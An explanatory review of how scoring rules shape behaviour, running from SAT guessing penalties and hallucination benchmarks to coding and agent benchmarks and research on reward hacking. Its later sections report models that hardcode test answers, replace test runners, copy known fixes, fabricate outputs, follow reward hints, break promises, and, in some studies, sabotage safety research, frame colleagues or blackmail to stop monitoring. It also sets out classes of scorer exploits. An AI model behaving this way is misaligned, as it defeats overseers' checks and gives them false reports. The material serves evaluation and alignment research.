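The old SAT, an American college entrance exam, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*. With this penalty, a blind guess on a five-option question gains nothing on average. A student who guesses on 20 such questions can expect 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which would add 4 points without the penalty but add 4 − 16 × 0.25 = 0 with it.

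The penalty removed the reward for blind guessing, but the exam still could not identify guesses, as the blog post *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014) points out. A student who made an honest mistake lost as many points as one who guessed wrong.

The SAT dropped its penalty for wrong answers in 2016. Education Week (2014) reported that the change was meant to take some of the strategy out of the test. The Los Angeles Times reported in *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) that officials hoped this and other changes would reduce the advantages of expensive private tutoring. Tutors can easily sell advice on when to guess, even though it has nothing to do with mathematics or reading.

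A related objection is that, under a penalty, scores depend on students' willingness to take risks. Suppose two students can each narrow ten questions down to two options, and one guesses while the other leaves them blank. With a penalty of 0.25 per wrong answer, each guess is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 points on average, so the student who guesses scores 3.75 points higher on average, despite knowing no more. The cautious student may have misunderstood the rule or disliked the risk of losing marks on an important exam.

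The objection that penalties for wrong answers make a score depend on boldness as well as knowledge is weaker for language models than for students. An examiner wants to know what a student has learned, so boldness distorts the result, but someone choosing a model also needs to know how often it will answer when it is likely to be wrong. Models are tested on thousands of questions, so one unlucky guess hardly affects the score. Because a net score still mixes knowledge with caution, it is best to publish accuracy and the share of wrong answers beside it.

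### Results on a benchmark that penalises errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark with a penalty of 1. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search tools. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open. The net score is

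100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

An answer that is accurate but not precise enough, such as 25 when the reference is 24.8, neither gains nor loses a point.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or giving an imprecise one, on the questions it did not answer correctly. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Wrong answers therefore made up 37% of the total (86% of the 43% that the model did not get right), or about 0.65 for every correct answer. The article instead reports 1.51 wrong answers for every correct one, which treats the 86% as a share of all questions.

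The next table uses the same arithmetic to fill in figures missing from the published results. The last row comes from a later version of the test.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
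| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-5 despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 1 may be too harsh and suggest 0.5 instead.

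Scores have since risen sharply. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still leads with 67. Its score comes mainly from knowing more, because it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) said much the same of the earlier Fable 5 in June. Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A model's net score can therefore improve even as it becomes more likely to guess.

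Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a capable model can guess very little. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. But a low rate alone isn't a sign of knowledge, since the third-lowest on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. It may even be easier for small models to recognise their limits. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model with no ability in the language can say it doesn't know, while one with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

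Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests achieve little while the main leaderboards reward accuracy. One leaderboard, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, has moved in their direction. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 dropped the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and added AA-Omniscience. But AA-Omniscience was only one of the ten benchmarks averaged in the index, and GPT-5.5 ranked first in April 2026 despite its 86% hallucination rate.

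### Different penalties for different uses

The strongest reason to doubt any single net score is that mistakes do more harm in some settings than in others. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, but a lawyer who files an invented citation may have to pay a penalty. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, and that one sanctions order exceeded $110,000.

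The size of the penalty can change which model ranks first. If Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon kept the same answers and the penalty rose from 1 to 9, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about −29. Carbon, with at least 45% of its answers correct and a hallucination rate of 4.2%, would score at least 24. A user who needs broad knowledge and can check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable, while one who can't check them might prefer Carbon.

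Open rubrics partly answer this objection, because evaluators can use the same questions to test a model at several penalties for wrong answers. If the prompt states each penalty, one model can in principle do best at all of them by guessing more when the penalty is low and less when it is high. With a hidden penalty, a developer has to choose one level of caution, which will be wrong for some users.

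However, a model could learn to obey a stated rule without becoming more careful in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how confident an answer should be. In their results, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining after a single sentence in the prompt instructed it to guess. Open rubrics show whether a model can adjust its caution, which is useful because a company could state the threshold in its product's standing instructions. Measuring the model's default behavior still requires tests that don't mention scoring.

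Instead of abstaining, a model could give its best guess and warn the user that it may be wrong, but such warnings are currently unreliable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and those without one 40.2%. Hedges therefore carry some information, but they scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

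Models also rarely warned users when a question left out something essential. Only 27 of 471 responses to such questions stated an assumption or pointed out the gap before answering. If a scorer gave credit for these warnings, a model could add one to every answer without losing points. Credit for abstaining is harder to exploit because a model that abstains gives up its chance of a full point.

Credit for abstaining could still do harm during training. Suppose an abstention scores 0.5 and a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. Attempts would average 0.1, so training would favour abstaining, and the model might stop trying before it had learned to solve the problem. The robot arm that kept holding its brick faced a similar incentive. This matters less for a question about an obscure birthday, because the model can't work out the answer by trying harder. Artificial Analysis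 (2025) similarly argues that models should never make up facts, but that risking failure is useful in tasks such as writing new software features.

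## Coding and agent tests that pass work not done

The usual scorer for software is a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the results that the program should give. A test suite checks only some of the behaviours a task requires, so a program can pass it and still get the rest wrong. Software still looks easier to score than factual answers or proofs, because a scorer can run a program and see what it does.

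### A function that returns the listed answers

Suppose a task asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. The visible tests require "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 2023 and 1900. The table compares three functions.

| Function | Tests passed | Reward for fraction passed | Reward for full pass only | Years wrong, 2001–2400 |
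|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for 2024, otherwise "no" | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| "Yes" if divisible by 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 |
| The full rule | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first function contains only the listed answers, yet it scores as high as the full rule. The second is nearly right but scores lower because one test happens to use a century year. Rewarding only a full pass widens the gap between them from 0.33 to 1, so a stricter reward doesn't make up for weak tests.

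*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which a coding agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, state the problem formally. Let B(T) be the behaviours that the tests check, B(P) those that the task requires and B(G) those of a known correct solution. For a fair task,

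B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

Passing the tests guarantees only the behavior they check, so a program can pass and still fail the task's other requirements. The correct solution does more than the task requires, because every solution makes some choices that the task leaves open. An auditor therefore can't mark a program wrong just for differing from the correct solution. The team looked for tests that check a stated or implied requirement, that the correct solution passes and that the submission fails.

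One AI agent wrote these tests and another checked that they followed from the task description. The tests revealed a violated requirement in 1,545 of 4,487 submissions that had passed, or 34.4%. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that software developers had screened, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose designers wrote new tests to avoid weak ones. One DeepSWE task required smaller compressed files. A submission cut off the end of the compressed data, which made the data unusable, but it passed because the benchmark's test compared only lengths.

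Most of the 34.4% may not be gaming, since overlooking a single requirement is enough to count. The figure also depends heavily on the auditor. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that AI reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE submissions (under 1%) to be wrong, while Yao and colleagues found faults in more than two-fifths on the same benchmark. Different standards may explain part of this gap, but it is too large to treat either figure as settled.

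### Paying for each test or for all of them

Verma trained on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a reward only for a full pass, which he calls a cliff. *RefineRL* (2026) compares this all-or-nothing reward with two forms of partial credit for competitive programming. If a program passes k of n tests before its first failure, the linear reward is k/n and the squared reward is (k/n)².

With ten tests, a program that passes only one scores 0.1 under the linear rule and 0.01 under the squared rule. Going from nine passes to ten adds 0.1 under the linear rule and 0.19 under the squared rule. The squared rule gives little credit for an answer that fits one easy test, and the last test passed adds the most. *Beyond Binary* (2026) instead weights the tests because they differ in difficulty. Without weights, if eight of ten tests use easy inputs, a program that ignores the hard cases would score 0.8 under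 the linear rule.

Partial credit is riskier when a program can earn it without passing any test. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a score of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. A small model trained this way to write Lua, a programming language, often produced a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The model solved fewer problems than a comparison model from the same project.

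A short calculation shows when this pays. Suppose an honest program solves the problem with probability s, crashes with probability c and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is

s + 0.2 × (1 − s − c).

Printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. Honest work earns more only if the solve rate, s, is greater than c/4, where c is the crash rate. A model that crashes 40% of the time therefore has to solve more than 10% of its problems to earn more than it would by printing "0".

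*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale. A program scores 0.2 if it is valid code, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 is for passing tests. If we ignore credit for passing only some of the tests, trying to solve the problems scores higher on average than printing a fixed string only if the model solves problems more often than its programs crash.

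Another option is to give credit for signs of progress that the model being trained can't write itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a scorer that gives credit when a program prints messages such as "loaded data". A separate copy of the model inserts those messages into the program. If the model being trained inserted them, it could earn credit by printing them without doing the steps.

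### An agent that did nothing

Many agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, which simulates customer service, check the state of a database or a website at the end of a task. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

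The agent was supposed to refuse some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer counted these as successes if the database stayed the same, so an agent that did nothing passed without looking up the ticket or reading the airline's rules. This is lucky credit, since leaving the database alone was the correct outcome.

Combining possible and impossible tasks in one score can also rank an agent that does some of the work below one that does none. Suppose an agent correctly refuses half of the impossible airline requests and completes 30% of the possible ones. It scores 0.5 × 38 + 0.3 × 62 = 37.6%, slightly below the 38% for an agent that does nothing. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would fix this, because the idle agent would score 100% on the impossible requests and zero on the possible ones.

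Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged results. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, the scorer ran each program on different numbers but always with the same data shape, which inflated scores by about 31 percentage points. Other errors made scores too low. Changes to live websites had broken part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, and lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.

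### Programs built to beat the scorer

A do-nothing agent finds only the loopholes that require no effort. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent to look for the others. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld. The researchers blamed a general failure to isolate the agent from the scorer.

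The group followed this with a study of ten benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, report near-perfect scores on nine of them, again with no task solved. They list eight types of weakness, which fall into four broad groups:

- The agent works in the same environment as the scorer, or has more permissions than the task needs.
- The reference answer is within the agent's reach.
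- The scorer runs material from the agent, or trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The check itself is loose, for example because it looks for a few words or uses an AI judge that can be misled by instructions in the answer.

The audit found 219 flaws. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a near-perfect score.

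These results give the highest score possible without doing the work. They don't measure how much of a published score is unearned, because the auditing program searched each scorer's code for weaknesses, whereas an ordinary model tries to complete the task. Rajan's figures illustrate the difference. An AI attacker found passing patches (sets of code changes) that behaved differently from the correct fix for 57.8% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. AI reviewers examined 873 passing solutions from a public training set, written by agents that were just doing the tasks, and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

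Ordinary models take shortcuts that are easy to reach, though some do so far more often than others. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, uses problems that programmers have already fixed in public projects, so the answers are online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at these problems by Claude Opus 4.8. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix.

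A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one itself. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a drop of about 103 tasks, or a quarter of the roughly 400 that the model had solved by retrieval. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another run of the benchmark. A model copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked.

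### A jump over one weekend

The company Poolside met this problem while training its model Laguna M.1. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run in which the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64% (from about 44%, if the 20% means percentage points). That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar jump.

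The cause was that the agent's copy of each software project, taken from before the fix, still included later changes in its stored history. The agent searched that history and found the solution. Poolside removed the later history, then read further in the transcripts and found attempts to get the solution from GitHub, web archives and collections of published software.

These were harder to stop. Blocking GitHub worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family, but the scorer needed the site to install software, and agents have legitimate reasons to read other projects' code. It was also unclear whether some cases were cheating. On one task from a different benchmark, an agent found a published program that solved a similar smaller problem and drew on it without copying it. Good programmers do this all the time, and Adams and colleagues decline to call it cheating.

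*Maco-RL* (2026) reports an experience similar to Poolside's, with models copying solutions from project history and leftover files during training as well as in benchmark tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Poolside produced its published scores using cleaned files and found no significant gaming in them. This finding is reassuring about known shortcuts, because Poolside built its AI judge to detect them.

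### Hiding tests and checking that doing nothing fails

An obvious fix for the leap-year function is to add tests that its author can't see. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the effect of hiding tests by changing them to contradict the task description. They told models to follow the description, so any pass meant that a model had cheated. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they couldn't check their work. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance. Read-only access stopped models from editing the tests, but not from writing programs that recognised particular inputs.

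Hidden tests also show how much the visible ones leave out. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests check features separately and the hidden ones combine them. A database program might join tables and group results correctly but fail when a query does both. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in all 30 tasks, but the gap between visible and hidden scores reached 21 points on the smaller projects and 100 on the largest. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. That term is too broad, because a program written in good faith would produce the same gap if it had a bug in how its features interact.

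Checking that doing nothing fails takes much less work. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch fails all 642 tasks in their revised version of SWE-bench Pro, and that each task's correct solution passes. But this check catches only the weakest tests. In one of the original tasks, the tests covered only error cases, so a function that always returned "false" passed. The team discarded that task and 32 others with insufficient tests.

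### Separating the agent from the scorer

Dan and colleagues also now apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there, instead of scoring the work in the environment where the agent produced it. This exposed several runs in which agents that couldn't download a software component had made a fake one. These runs all passed in the agent's own environment and failed in the fresh copy.

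The next table shows the measured effects of blocking access to known fixes and of two changes to the instructions that Zhong and colleagues tried. The first two rows show scores, where lower is more accurate, and the other rows show cheating rates.

| Repair | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove history, restrict web access | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
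| Remove history, restrict web access | Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Tell the model to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, short contradictory tasks | 92% | 1% |
| Let the model hand the task to a person | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Let the model hand the task to a person | o3, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |

The instructions worked very well for GPT-5, but the option to hand over a task helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Poolside found that telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the copying but didn't end it. Such instructions are worth adding because they take almost no effort and make clear that the model wasn't allowed to copy, but they can't replace isolation.

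It is hard to isolate the scorer from the agent after a benchmark is built. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then attacked it again. The repairs blocked nearly all the original exploits, but the second attack found new ones on most benchmarks. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had better designs. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four were still vulnerable, and the attacker found no exploits in WebArena or OSWorld. Where the agent and scorer ran in the same process, patches didn't help much and the benchmark needed a redesign.

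### Reading transcripts and testing the repairs

Transcripts can reveal shortcuts that the result doesn't show. On GSO, a benchmark for making software faster, *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests missed. AI monitors help read transcripts but are unreliable on long tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. Poolside also uses regular human review, because an AI judge instructed to find known tricks will miss new ones.

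New tests meant to block wrong patches also need checking. Rajan had a language model write such tests, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution. An AI judge was no substitute for running the tests. It was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it said a test blocked a wrong patch and running the test could check the claim. When Rajan kept only tests that the correct solution passed and the wrong patch failed, the method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set.

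SWE-bench Pro has had the most thorough repair so far. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose problems models had seen in training. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, after a review that took 23 engineers 404 hours. Many of the faults had made correct solutions fail, so the best system, Claude Opus 5, now scores 99.4% even with the shortcuts blocked. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks, and 23 still accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix.

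## Whether training on gameable scorers teaches a general pursuit of the score

Repairing a benchmark blocks the shortcuts its designers know about. How much this helps depends on what a model learned from being rewarded for shortcuts. Suppose a model often passed its coding tasks in training by editing the test file. It may have learned just to edit test files, or it may have learned to work out what a scorer rewards and supply that. In the second case, it will also look for ways to get high scores from an AI judge or a human marker. Poolside's model, which searched project histories for known fixes, could have learned either that specific trick or the general strategy.

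Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, which it treats as a rote pattern, from the behaviour of a model that wants high reward or wants developers to select it for use. A developer can remove a rote pattern by closing one loophole, but a general pursuit of the score would carry over to every scorer that has a loophole.

### Gaming in eight settings

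*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often models game tasks given to them after training. Its test suite has eight settings, two of which are easy and hard versions of the same coding task.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link more often with friendly customers than with hostile ones |
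| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy and hard | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, two actions | Choosing a misaligned action that earns high reward |

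Every frontier model tested gamed the scorer at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In one case, though, Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file where an article should have been, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

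The suite's comparison of models before and after reasoning training is more useful. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, mostly on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. After it, the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

The rise outside coding suggests models learned more than coding tricks. But some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in complicated tasks, such as data entry, to game them, so part of the rise reflects greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the training rewarded exploits or taught a style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to notice.

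More reasoning on a given task had a weaker effect. All six tested models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. Every model had at least one setting in which extra effort reduced gaming.

Telling models to skip a task they couldn't solve cut gaming in data entry to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the coding settings. Instructions forbidding the specific exploit brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero, but again made less difference in coding. Developers can't name every exploit in advance, so these results probably overstate how well such instructions would work in practice.

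*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games with planted loopholes. Here too, instructions to obey the rules reduced gaming but did not end it, and models generally gamed more as difficulty increased. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had exploited a loophole tended to do so again.

### Changing what the grader rewards

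OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader (the scorer) and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify because, whenever the grader rewards good work, it behaves just like a model that aims to do the task well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The method has four steps:

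1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. Generate a matching set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without stating either preference, and count how often each copy uses the style.

The measure is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite.

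Suppose a model sometimes writes Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists. It uses them 80% of the time when the grader rewards them and users dislike them, and 30% of the time when the preferences are swapped. Its grader gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero.

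The documents must say that the grader and another party want different things. In early experiments they gave only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want them too, and started using them. The documents also never show an AI model following the grader, so a gap can't come from models imitating that behavior.

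Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3. None had received safety training. The average gap across 14 coding evaluations grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises.

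The team then studied honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
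| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents made it lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and a test that visibly rewarded honesty would have made the model look trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

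To check the method, the team trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the gaps showed whom each model was trained to please. They did in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 results also come from one training run and mostly short tasks. The team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in another model could just mean that the documents failed.

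### A hint worth decoding

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of checkpoints from the same run. The model is asked for one kind of number, odd or even, while a stray field contains a hint that the other kind earns the reward. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the hint.

One explanation is confusion, since a person might also wonder why the field was there. Several variations make this less likely:

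- The model followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss".
- The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted.
- It did so even when told that a person would review its reasoning, which it sometimes dismissed as a bluff.
- It decoded a hint written in a programming language that is notorious for being almost unreadable.

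The decoding is the best evidence here for a general pursuit of the score, because the model had to work to find out what would be rewarded. The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. Readers disagreed in the comments about whether safety training had removed the tendency or partly taught the model to recognise such tests. They also disagreed about motive. One argued that a model with long-term plans of its own wouldn't reveal itself over such an obvious trick, so this one probably just wanted reward for the task at hand. Someone from the project replied that the reasoning was too tangled to show a motive, and that nothing in training so far had given the model a reason to hide.

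### Following the scorer without looking for it

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested whether models learn more than specific tricks by fine-tuning them on 13 types of coding exploit and giving them problems with 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen could find new types of exploit but rarely used them unprompted, so what carries over depends on the model as well as the training.

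Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, make the strongest case that models learn tricks. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks, which were supposed to prevent any single hack from working on all of them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. It even found a trick that worked on almost every task, replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

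Both models then gamed unfamiliar tasks more often than before training, but unevenly. In a maze task, they could have searched the files, found the scoring program and seen that it was easy to game. They seldom looked, but succeeded when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them. A general drive for reward should have raised gaming more evenly. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced such a drive, and that a small penalty on length may have discouraged exploration.

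Højmark and colleagues reached a different conclusion about reward-hacking models built from the same two base models. Training on coding tasks with editable tests raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents in their study never mentioned test files or any other exploit, so a set of learned hacks can't easily explain why the models changed how they wrote lists.

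The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. The documents describe what the grader likes, so the gap shows whether a model follows a preference it already knows. In the maze, the model had to find out for itself what the scorer rewarded. The models that learned to hack seem to have become more willing to act on a scorer's preferences without getting much better at discovering them. The o3 checkpoint that decoded the unreadable hint was better at investigating, but it had been through a far larger training run.

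Some evidence also comes from inside a model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity when it hacked coding tests with its activity when it declined to. They found a pattern that distinguished the two and limited it whenever it grew too strong. This reduced hacking in coding, and patterns taken from coding also reduced it in tasks written in ordinary language. A trick for editing test files would be useless in those tasks, so the patterns probably reflect something more general, though it may be no more specific than a readiness to cut corners.

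### Spread from gaming to other misconduct

A model that learns to game its scorer may also misbehave in ways that earn no score. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* when it results from narrow training. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which an assistant gamed its task. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the models went on to game new tasks, including more realistic ones, and to use more serious kinds of hack. Some, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

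These models copied examples of gaming and never found a loophole themselves. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues), came closer to real training. Its models learned about a few hacks from prompts or synthetic documents and were then trained on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that those hacks worked on. One hack ended the program before any test could run. Jose and Stastny report in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the resulting models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

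When the study's training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but they mostly did not develop the wider misconduct. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like a cheater, whereas one with permission learns only how to pass the tests.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests required wrong answers, then gave it chances to frame a colleague for misconduct or blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Learning to hack raised its overall misalignment score. In runs with "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" added to the prompt, the score stayed close to that of models that never learned to hack.

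They then tried to give permission to hack in advance by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than the models without the documents. Its misalignment scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A model's stated view of gaming is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to game will affect its behaviour.

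Other reproductions found less misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but misconduct varied widely between models and runs. The highest average rate across six evaluations was 14.8%. About four-fifths of that came from one evaluation, in which the model framed a colleague 71% of the time. Telling the model it was allowed to hack had no clear benefit, but this test used one run per prompt on one small model, whereas Jose and Stastny used five runs.

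Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misconduct, even when they ordered the model never to hack and then rewarded it for hacking. This suggests that breaking instructions isn't enough to make a model misbehave elsewhere. They suspect that the documents and hints in other studies lead a model to treat all hacking as one trait that people disapprove of, whereas their models found the hacks unaided. But Anthropic's models misbehaved with hints alone, so documents can't be necessary. A commenter on their post recalls several unpublished attempts that also produced no misalignment. If so, the published cases of misalignment look more typical than they are.

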